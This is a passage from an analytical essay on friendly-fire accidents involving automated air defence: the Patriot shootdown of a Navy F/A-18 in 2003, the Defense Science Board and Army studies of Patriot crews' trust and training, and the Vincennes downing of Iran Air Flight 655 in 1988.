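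### The F/A-18 and the order to bring launchers to ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before a Patriot could fire. According to Hawley, they had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify targets, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Keeping the launchers on standby in automatic mode nominally restored a human decision to fire, but the operators made that decision through an order that sounded like preparation. Unlike semi-automatic mode, this arrangement has no separate step for authorising a particular engagement, so the order to make the launchers ready is also the order to fire if the computer has already identified a target.

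Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk alongside another F/A-18. They were near Karbala, where American troops were advancing on Baghdad. Riggs had attended intelligence briefings that predicted heavy attacks there by missiles with chemical warheads.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) uses a summary that Central Command released 20 months after the shootdown to describe how the error spread. One Patriot battery took White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's information and coordination central, which wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and decided that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly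 confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile."

According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, the missile symbol seen by the second battery, Echo, looked highly credible and unlike any false track the crew had seen before. They say it indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, that it had been launched from Iraq, and that it would land on Echo's position.

The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted the batteries to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know they were in automatic mode or had forgotten under pressure what the order would do. Two missiles launched immediately. A table like the one for Rushby's autopilot shows why no one had noticed the wrong belief earlier.

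| Event | Launchers | Engagement mode | Will the battery fire by itself? | What the tactical director expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders introduce the second look | Standby | Automatic | No | No launch |
| A missile track appears | Standby | Automatic | No | No launch |
| Director orders launchers to ready | Ready | Automatic | Yes | No launch yet |

White radioed that he could see the launches and tried to evade the missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported his father's account that they destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. Echo's display showed the ballistic missile as destroyed, and the crew celebrated.

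### What the missiles were aimed at

The sources agree that no ballistic missile was there, but they differ on what the radars had detected. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created a track where there was nothing. As the interceptors approached it, their seekers searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18, which "was simply in the wrong place at the wrong time." In Central Command's account, the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Hawley's explanation of the final seconds is an inference, and Scharre, who got it from Hawley, presents it only as a possibility.

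Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had exposed Patriot's poor record in the 1991 Gulf War, offered an explanation that could reconcile the two. MIT Technology Review reports his hypothesis that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals. Those signals could have generated false targets, which the system then matched to real aircraft nearby. Postol also said that the interceptors had made significant course corrections to reach the jets, which fits Hawley's idea that a missile set out towards one thing and hit another.

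A firmer answer may be impossible because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working that night. Soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down.

On either account the system made a serious error. People knew that errors of this type occurred, but nobody could have predicted when this one would happen. Before the invasion, Riggs watched false missile tracks appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait. Once an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had seen them too, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

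Echo's crew therefore cannot have believed that the system was infallible. But they had no reliable way to tell a false track from a real one, and this track looked better than the earlier false ones. Neither the Army nor Raytheon could yet explain the false track, so its cause counts as intrinsic unpredictability under the convention that hidden state includes only facts that somebody could have delivered in time.

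The agreement between batteries misled the operators further. Reports of the same missile from several radars are strong evidence only if the radars' errors are independent. In a hypothetical case where two batteries each mistake one aircraft in a hundred for a missile, both will mistake the same aircraft once in ten thousand if their errors are independent, but once in a hundred if the errors always share a cause. Interference between radars would have been such a cause, and a battalion centre that passed one battery's report to another would have made the report seem further confirmed.

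### Whether knowing the mode would have saved the aircraft

The sources dispute the battery's mode in the Tornado case, but not in this one. Hawley and Scharre both say the battery was in automatic mode, and Riggs's sources describe an automated launch. They disagree about what the battalion meant by its order. The Washington Post writes that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but Central Command's summary, quoted by NBC News, says only that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles were launched. That matches Hawley's account of an order to make ready. However, the summary also says that the centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they already intended to fire.

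How much the mode confusion mattered depends on what the director intended. If, as Hawley says, the director wanted only to prepare, knowing the batteries' mode would have led the director to keep the launchers on standby for a few more seconds. Someone could have used that time to check the track's speed, which according to Riggs was available by pressing a tab on the console and would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone checked. If the staff had already decided to shoot, the automatic mode only made the launch happen sooner, and the harm came from their confidence in the track.

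Hawley is the more credible source on this point. The Army chose Hawley to study the human side of the shootdowns, and Hawley discussed them with the senior officer who led its inquiry. Central Command's finding that the battery reached launch status in breach of procedure also fits a muddled order better than a deliberate one. However, the summary does not identify the procedure that was breached, and Hawley's account is the only evidence of the director's state of mind.

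The same uncertainty makes the mistake hard to classify. If the director had no way to see the batteries' mode from the battalion centre, the mode was a hidden state, and a display or a spoken report from each battery would have remedied this. If the director knew the mode but forgot what "ready" would do, the director's mental model failed under pressure. Hawley's wording is consistent with both explanations. In either case, the launchers and the automatic mode worked as designed, and an observer who knew the two settings could have predicted the launch with near certainty.

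Two later events suggest roughly what different beliefs and more time could achieve with the same equipment. The first came minutes after White's death, about 100 miles to the south. Riggs's sources say that the symbol for the second F/A-18 changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on the screens of another battery, Alpha. Alpha received orders to launch, but its officers held fire to examine the flight data more closely, and the aircraft survived. Alpha was further from the front and had more time than Echo, so its restraint does not prove that Echo could have done the same. It does show that a crew that stopped to look could detect this kind of error from the information on a Patriot console.

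The next day, after Echo had lost contact with the battalion centre, its own system displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, and this time nobody died. But the radar still had the same faults, and a crew that disbelieves every alarm will also ignore a real missile. Echo's soldiers had learned that their system could be wrong, but not how to tell when it was. Fifteen simultaneous missiles were also much easier to doubt than one that appeared to be heading for their own position.

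After the second shootdown, Hawley writes, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to engage even in self-defence, and a battery could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force controller. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, although Iraq fired no more missiles for it to intercept.

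## What the Defense Science Board and Army researchers concluded about Patriot

After the war, two groups studied why Patriot units had been prone to shooting down friendly aircraft. A Defense Science Board (2005) task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from Army and Air Force investigators, Central Command and Raytheon. Psychologists at the Army Research Laboratory studied the crews and their training in the summer and autumn of 2004. The two groups reached similar conclusions, though not fully independently, because both drew on the same military inquiries. However, the task force finished its work before the psychologists had reported anything.

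### The Board's public findings

The Pentagon classified the task force's full report and released a short summary in January 2005. In the summary, the Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, with eight of nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable. The board was more cautious about the friendly-fire incidents, which involved complex chains of failures and often left too little data to establish exact causes. It described several weaknesses that had made such incidents more likely, but did not rank the causes.

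One problem was the encrypted Mode 4 of IFF, which "performed very poorly." This was no surprise, because it had also done poorly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. The Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4 and add safe return corridors, which would help crews recognise friendly aircraft by their route.

Air defence systems also shared too little information. The Board found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft lacked the communication links to exchange data routinely and the methods to match their tracks, although people tended to assume they did both. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone," in close contact only with its battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that connection was weak. Someone elsewhere might know that an aircraft was friendly but have no way to tell the crew in time,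 and better training in how Patriot works would not have solved this problem.

Finally, the Board found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the war. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in airspace where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the Board rounds to 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The Board called for more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

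Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes two unclassified extracts from the full report. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities and needs into account when it develops equipment.) In these extracts, the Board recommends a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training on confusing scenarios "that contain unbriefed surprises." The Board criticised the Army for preparing Patriot and its crews for one kind of war and using them in another. Neither the extracts nor the summary describes the software as erratic.

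### How often a "missile" label could be right

The 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles greatly affects how far a crew should trust the computer. Suppose the computer recognises every real missile but also mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. For every real missile, it would then mislabel four friendly aircraft. Only one in five "missiles" on the screen would be real, even though the computer classifies 99.9% of aircraft correctly.

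If there are R friendly aircraft for every missile and the computer mislabels a fraction f of those aircraft as missiles, the chance that a "missile" label is right is 1 / (1 + Rf). The table applies this formula to the Board's ratio. The error rates are illustrative, not measured from Patriot.

| Friendly aircraft mislabelled | False labels per real missile | Chance that a "missile" label is right |
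|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 96% |

How often a "missile" label is correct depends on the traffic as well as on the computer. In a heavy missile attack, with only four friendly aircraft for every missile, a computer that mislabels one aircraft in 1,000 would give a correct "missile" label 99.6% of the time. Operators who learned to trust the software under those conditions would be right to do so, but the same trust would be badly misplaced in Iraq, even with the same software.

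Nine of the eleven targets (82%) that US Patriot units engaged in the war were ballistic missiles, and the units shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Wrong labels were more common than wrongful shots because crews sometimes held their fire. Riggs's sources described a second F/A-18 that appeared as a missile and fifteen false missiles that appeared at once. Adding these to the two shootdowns gives 18 false labels against nine real missiles, so a missile label would have been right one time in three. This estimate is very rough because it relies on anonymous accounts and other false labels may have gone unreported.

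Of the ten targets that US units engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles, but the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it is consistent with the British board's view that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for Iraq.

Sorties are a crude unit for this calculation because some aircraft may never have come near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, each of which could have misclassified them. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could easily lead to a shootdown.

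A label that is right 20% of the time is still a serious warning, and a crew that ignored it would miss real missiles. The crew needs a second source of evidence. For example, if a call to air controllers ruled out nine in ten false labels and no real missiles, the number of false labels per real missile would fall from four to 0.4, and the remaining labels would be right 71% of the time. This would work only if the controllers knew something the computer had not already used to choose the label. An isolated battery might be unable to make such a call.

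### The Patriot Vigilance project

The Army psychologists' study began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss in Texas, where the Army trained its air defence soldiers. As Hawley recalls, Vane asked how to establish vigilance at the proper time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project, and Hawley was its technical lead. The team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. Vane wanted to know how the Army had got into a situation in which such incidents were almost inevitable, rather than read another account of what each crew had done.

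Hawley's diagram of causes starts with "undisciplined automation," in which designers automate tasks, and users adopt the result, without enough thought about how it affects human performance. Operators are left with the tasks the machine cannot handle. Patriot's developers gave little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. They also neglected how reliable the crew and the machine would be together.

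The tasks that automation leaves to operators can make it hard for them to learn how the system works. Hawley and colleagues explain that people need a coherent set of tasks to form a suitable mental model. An operator who only does unrelated tasks, such as entering settings and answering alarms, may never see how the system gets from a radar signal to a label. The design of the job can then lead the operator to a mistaken model, even if no one has taught them anything false.

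Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged the Army to trust it. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, but no shootdowns. According to Hawley, the Army became complacent and afterwards reduced the experience of its crews and the amount of training they received.

Training also rewarded the wrong skills. Hawley writes that crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by mastering routines. Evaluators checked whether crews performed the drills satisfactorily, so the crews and their commanders came to believe that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the engagement control station and the battalion centre. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained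 to such a limited standard."

The diagram ends with automation bias among the operators. Hawley cautions against blaming them for it, since they largely did what the Army had taught them. The decisions that led to their mistakes went back years and involved designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders.

A paper on automated air defence that Hawley wrote in 1992, but did not publish at the time, makes this explanation more credible. A warrant officer who had worked on the Army's inquiry told Hawley that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. But Hawley already had a theory when he joined the project, and Vane had complained of "absolute trust in automation" from the start. The diagram does not show how much each cause contributed, and some of the evidence behind it is classified. The diagram also overstates how much at least some soldiers trusted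 the automation, because members of the battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown had seen false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion.

In a letter published in Armed Forces Journal as *Controlling armed robots* (2011), Hawley called brittleness the "core issue" with Patriot and said that inadequate crew training had made it worse.

### How a fault known to testers surprised the crews

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley reports that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and that information about it did not reach operator training, tactics or units' standing procedures. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence. Users either did not hear about the problem or did little about it, and they continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

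The earlier measure of surprise can illustrate the effect. Suppose tests had shown that one "missile" label in 20 was wrong. A wrong label would then carry 4.3 bits of surprise for a tester who knew this rate, but 10 bits for a crew that believed the rate was one in 1,000. The difference of more than 5 bits would come entirely from the crew not knowing the error rate that the Army had measured.

Hawley writes that human factors specialists are very good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with an automated system, but poor at predicting how many there will be or when. A warning about the kind of error to expect would have given crews a reason to look for evidence about the particular track in front of them, though it would not have told them which labels were false.

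The warning did not get through partly because developers and crews relied on each other. According to Hawley, developers assumed that operators would compensate for Patriot's known classification errors, but nobody tested this assumption. Operators had learned to trust the classifications and did not expect these errors.

Army procedures also required a stronger response to equipment problems than to training problems. If a test revealed an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. The evaluator could also tell the commands responsible for training when a test showed that soldiers did not understand the equipment, but could not require them to respond. Officials often dismissed human errors as isolated training issues that they could fix later, but they rarely did.

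The tests were poorly suited to finding operators' mistaken beliefs. The Army classified soldiers' performance as support, not as part of the system's performance, so testers concentrated on hardware and software. They relied on questionnaires to learn about the operators. But operators who are unfamiliar with a system's new functions "don't know what they don't know," as Hawley puts it, and cannot report the gaps in their understanding.

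The Army's human factors specialists missed the problem too. Hawley reviewed about 20 years of their assessments of Patriot and found no discussion of whether operators could supervise the automation effectively or were adequately trained to do so. The specialists had kept using methods designed for manually operated equipment after the operator's job became supervisory.

### The 2006 test and later reforms

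The Army responded to the shootdowns with a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 and a new fire coordination centre at battalion level. The centre resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis ship, and the Army hoped the centre could take over firing decisions from the small crews in the control stations. Hawley notes that it would have to give a better picture of the airspace without taking too long. He says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British inquiry put it at about one minute. The British figure is probably more reliable because it comes from a detailed investigation of the accident. Even a minute leaves little time to consult a larger team.

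From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team followed the soldiers who would test the new arrangement. They completed their training events but did not reach their performance objectives. During the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent," as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software.

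The soldiers' poor preparation also made the results hard to interpret. Hawley points out that when inexperienced people do badly in a test of a new system, nobody can tell whether the fault lies with the system, the people or both. Testers sometimes compensate by scripting events that the participants can manage, and Hawley saw a great deal of this in 2006. The Army could have separated the two causes by training the soldiers properly before the test. The request to release the software for use mostly left out the human problems.

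Hawley considers the most important improvement by 2017 to be the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army had also increased oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors taught operators how to query the system to check its classifications. The Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

However, courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on from hands-on jobs before they became truly proficient. Tests of software upgrades continued to produce incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. This suggests that crews had learned to recognise particular past failures better than to judge unfamiliar ones.

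The interviews that Drzymala and colleagues published in 2019 point to the same weakness. The operators they interviewed averaged 2.9 years of experience with Patriot, compared with 13 for the trainers. Soldiers said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. An operator might know which settings to adjust after receiving a message, but not how this would affect the system.

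Drzymala and colleagues also asked which single skill would most improve supervisory control. Of the 31 answers, eight were knowledge of the system and seven were critical or adaptive thinking. They recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and what its limitations are, and helping them form a mental model early in training. They did not test whether this training would reduce errors.

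### Whether reliable supervision is a reasonable demand

Hawley became less optimistic over the years about what training could achieve. In 2017, Hawley wrote that reliable supervisory control of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation." A supervisor has to stay alert through long periods when nothing unusual happens and also follow the wider situation well enough to know when to intervene, and people do both badly. Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job.

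If Hawley is right, correcting operators' mistaken beliefs would solve only part of the problem. An operator may know exactly how Patriot misclassifies aircraft and still be inattentive during the one minute that matters. Hawley calls this a dangerous middle ground, where automation is too unreliable to leave alone but people cannot dependably step in when it fails. The official requirement for "positive human control" does not solve this problem, because in practice it may mean little more than having someone at the console.

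The Patriot evidence does not fully support such a pessimistic view. The crews of 2003 and the soldiers in the 2006 test were poorly trained, so their failures do not show what an experienced crew could achieve. Hawley also points to air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where people perform reliably in complex and unpredictable conditions. These organisations train their members to stay wary and to notice small errors before they grow. In 2017, Hawley judged that Patriot units did not yet meet that standard.

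Hawley wants to keep automatic fire for large missile attacks, where operators who trust the system too little can cause harm by holding it back. Hawley advises crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely, and to practise on difficult cases. Developers should also test a design with operators while there is still time to change it.

### Trust and predictability in the Board's later studies

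The Defense Science Board returned to these problems in two broader studies of military autonomy. One, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), dealt mainly with unmanned vehicles. The Board thought that these vehicles were already serving the armed forces well, but that the forces underused autonomy technology. It found that commanders and operators did not trust autonomous functions to work as intended in all situations. It also linked brittle designs to friendly-fire deaths, citing research on Patriot by Hawley and Anna Mares. Its proposals included interfaces that show users the basis for a system's decisions, ways to measure users' trust, and training that explicitly builds trust.

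The last proposal is hard to reconcile with the Board's 2005 findings, which criticised a protocol under which operators learned to trust the software. Building trust is useful only if the system is reliable in the conditions where people will use it. The Defense Science Board (2016) handled this better by asking for an "appropriate calibration" of trust, and warned that trusting a system too much or too little leads people to misuse it. It wanted operators to understand a machine's basic competence and to know when it might be working outside its design assumptions.

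The 2016 study also identified four qualities whose absence makes appropriate trust difficult. The Board did not apply them to Patriot, but the loss of the first F/A-18 illustrates the absence of each.

| Quality | Meaning | Example from the F/A-18 shootdown |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | People can see relevant information about the machine | The tactical director may have had no view of the batteries' mode |
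| Predictability | People can anticipate what the machine will do next | The director did not expect an order to make launchers ready to cause a launch |
| Directability | People can correct or stop the machine in time | Automatic mode left the crew few ways to influence the engagement |
| Auditability | The machine keeps a record that explains its actions | The battalion's data recorders were not working |

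The Defense Science Board points out that a machine can show its current state clearly and still give people too little information about what it will do next. A Patriot display that read "automatic mode, launchers on standby" would have been accurate and complete, but the director would still have had to work out what would happen when a launcher became ready. A message that the battery would fire as soon as a launcher became ready would have spared the director that inference. The Board did not test whether such warnings improve operators' decisions.

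## The Aegis cruiser Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Unlike the computers in the Patriot shootdowns, which labelled friendly jets as missiles, the Aegis computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. The crew nevertheless told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The case shows that people can make fatal mistakes even when the system works as designed.

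Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report appears in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), with comments by two superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ship's data tapes recorded the airliner's position second by second and the buttons that most operators pressed, but not what the captain and the two officers beside him did at their own displays. Dotterway notes in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on the incident, that the crew's internal voice circuit was not recorded either. Fogarty therefore had to rely on the crew's memories of what they told one another.

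### A gunfight beneath an airway

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark by mistake, and the Navy then stressed to its captains that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. American ships had a standing instruction to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they had identified it.

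On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired towards the helicopter of the Vincennes, whose crew had never been in combat. The cruiser and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, pursued the gunboats and opened fire at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, and climbed along its usual airway towards the ships. One of the cruiser's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre.

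Captain Will Rogers kept his display on the gunboats and left the air picture to others. He had moved his most trusted air defence officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also handled the radio link to headquarters, and a less experienced officer took the post of air warfare coordinator. The identification supervisor worked out what each aircraft was, and the tactical information coordinator managed tracks and data links. People made the decision to fire, since Rogers had to turn a key and others had to authorise the missiles at their consoles.

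### What the system recorded and what the crew reported

The table compares the recorded data with what the Department of Defense learned from the crew. Many entries in the last column are recollections given days later.

| Local time | Range, nautical miles | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 feet; civilian code 6760 in Mode 3 | "Unknown assumed enemy" |
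| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots; Mode 3 only | A military code in Mode 2; possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet, 350 knots | An F-14 closing on the ship; one officer suggests an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 feet, 360 knots | 9,000 to 10,500 feet; some recall a descent |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 feet, 371 knots | 11,000 feet according to one operator, 7,700 and 7,800 according to two others |
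| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Descending and speeding up |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet, 383 knots; first missile hits | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

The ship's radio warnings show that the crew received accurate altitudes. At 10:21 an operator addressed an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 feet. A minute later, operators gave the altitude as 9,000 and then 10,000 feet in warnings on two frequencies. All these figures matched the system's data, so the operators were reporting that the aircraft was climbing while calling it a fighter.

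At 10:21 the air defence officer told headquarters that the ship would engage an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Headquarters agreed but wanted a warning first. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held fire because his crew had detected none of the radar emissions that might have confirmed a fighter. Another officer had called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge this. He turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and the first missile launched 17 seconds later.

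### How a fighter's IFF code became attached to the airliner

The identification supervisor could see IFF replies in two places. The console's readout showed replies that the computer had matched to a track. A separate box, the remote control indicator, showed replies from a chosen zone, called the gate, without matching them to tracks. Fogarty reconstructed the error as follows.

1. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the supervisor selected its symbol and placed the gate over the airfield to interrogate it.
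2. The supervisor kept the symbol selected for almost 90 seconds. It moved across the screen with the airliner, but the gate stayed near Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to move it by hand.
3. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered with code 1100 in Mode 2. Layers of air near the sea were trapping radio waves that day, which allowed signals to travel unusually far.
4. The box displayed this reply while the airliner's symbol was still selected, and the supervisor took it for the airliner's.
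5. Intelligence had linked code 1100 to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on a large display.

Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the Mode 2 reply. It could have been an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. The explanation that the reply came from another aircraft is still strong, because it fits the settings of the supervisor's equipment and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus that could reply in Mode 2.

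After the report of a military (Mode 2) code, the tactical information coordinator interrogated the aircraft again and received only the civilian (Mode 3) reply. The whole case for an F-14 rested on one Mode 2 reply, so the failure to obtain a second should have weakened it considerably. The civilian reply alone did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3 and sometimes followed airways.

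The supervisor may have wrongly believed that the gate followed the selected symbol, or may have known that it did not and forgotten under pressure. An operator who remembered how the gate worked would have moved it onto the airliner and sent another IFF query. In the Department of Defense's shorter public version of the report, Fogarty asks the Navy to find a way to make the gate follow the selected track, and to review how it trains IFF operators.

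The crew may have accepted the code more easily because they already expected an F-14. Several people remembered hearing that the ship's signals intelligence room had reported one, though the operator there denied it. The supervisor had also checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history, attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

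Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, while Iran's F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day from there. On an ordinary morning, an unknown aircraft taking off was much more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. Iranian F-4s had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle in April, so the gunfight made a fighter more likely than usual, though nobody could say by how much.

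### Track 4474 and track 4131

American and allied ships shared their radar pictures over a data link, and each ship had its own block of track numbers. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, also detected it and reported it as 4131. The Aegis computer matched the two tracks as one aircraft and replaced 4474 with 4131. According to Dotterway, who interviewed Rogers, it did this without alerting the operators.

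The number 4474 soon came back into use. The British warship HMS Manchester joined the link and transmitted it as the label of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles from the Vincennes. Dotterway identifies this aircraft as a US Navy A-6 and traces the number to an American destroyer that had chosen it by chance.

Rogers believed that this coincidence misled his crew. In his account, he asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away, not knowing that its number had changed. Someone typed the old number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, which called up the A-6. Rogers was told that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet, descending, and flying at 459 knots.

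One piece of evidence on the tapes supports this. During the same minute, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, while the system was showing an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385 knots.

Dotterway also compared 18 recollections of the airliner's altitude with the recorded values. Most of the recollections for times before 10:23 were fairly close. Of the ten for 10:23 onwards, nine were too low, by about 3,000 to 7,000 feet. Dotterway concludes that the crew had mixed up two aircraft and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought.

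Fogarty had found no track crossover, meaning that the link had never applied the number 4131 to two aircraft at once. This does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which requires only that somebody looked up 4474 after that number had been reassigned to another aircraft.

The timing is a more serious objection. The system dropped the A-6's track about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so the track was no longer there by about 10:23:45. The tactical information coordinator remembered reporting a falling altitude after that, when the airliner was 11, 10 and 9 miles away. Those reports cannot have come from looking up 4474.

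The recollections are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. On the evening of 3 July, the Vincennes sent a message describing the target as descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, with a Mode 3 code of 6675. The identification supervisor later recalled all three figures, and several others recalled the same altitude. But no recorded reply from the airliner contained the code 6675, and Fogarty noticed that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck. The witnesses may have remembered the message, or the message may have been based on the same people's mistaken reports, so their agreement adds little.

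Cox presents the confusion of track numbers as fact, which is more than the evidence supports. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article that re-examined Fogarty's data, calls it one possible explanation. The confusion could well account for a false report at 20 miles, and that report could have prepared the crew to believe the later ones.

### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator may have made the mistake by calling out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or by swapping range and altitude on the read-out. This is quite plausible because the airliner was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away, so a shrinking range in miles could easily pass for a falling altitude in thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 11,000 feet until it was 11 miles away, and then at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away,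 which is what someone who mistook range for altitude would have reported.

The investigation's third explanation was psychological. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed, suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a scenario may unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The coordinator was certainly convinced that an F-14 was attacking. He told investigators that he used every gap on the circuit to remind the officers of the approaching aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

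Scenario fulfilment is difficult to test, because almost any mistake that agrees with a person's expectations would count as an example. It also fits well with the simpler explanations. An operator expecting a climb would probably have noticed that "10" was an odd altitude after "12", but one expecting an attack had no reason to look again.

Others then repeated the error without checking it. The read-out directly in front of the air defence officer beside Rogers showed the altitude increasing, but he accepted the coordinator's reports because he trusted the people making them. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." His error was the opposite of automation bias, because he relied on his colleagues over the machine.

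He also told Rogers that the aircraft had left its flight path and moved into an attack profile. He remembered the aircraft veering towards the Elmer Montgomery after Rogers ordered the crew to illuminate it with a fire control radar. The tapes show that the aircraft held an almost constant course, between about 207 and 211 degrees, from 10:21 until the missiles hit. They also show that the Vincennes had not yet assigned a radar to illuminate it, so any turn would not have been a response to the radar.

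### What the displays left out

Rogers and his senior officers sat before four large screens that showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time. To find an aircraft's altitude, an officer had to look down at a small numeric read-out for the selected track. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, he had to compare the current number with an earlier one from memory. Rogers had selected a gunboat rather than the aircraft, and he generally left the read-outs to operators he considered better trained to use them.

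After visiting a replica of the consoles, Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and separating crucial information from the rest. Such a label would have shown everyone that the coordinator's reports were wrong. The incident prompted years of research on naval displays.

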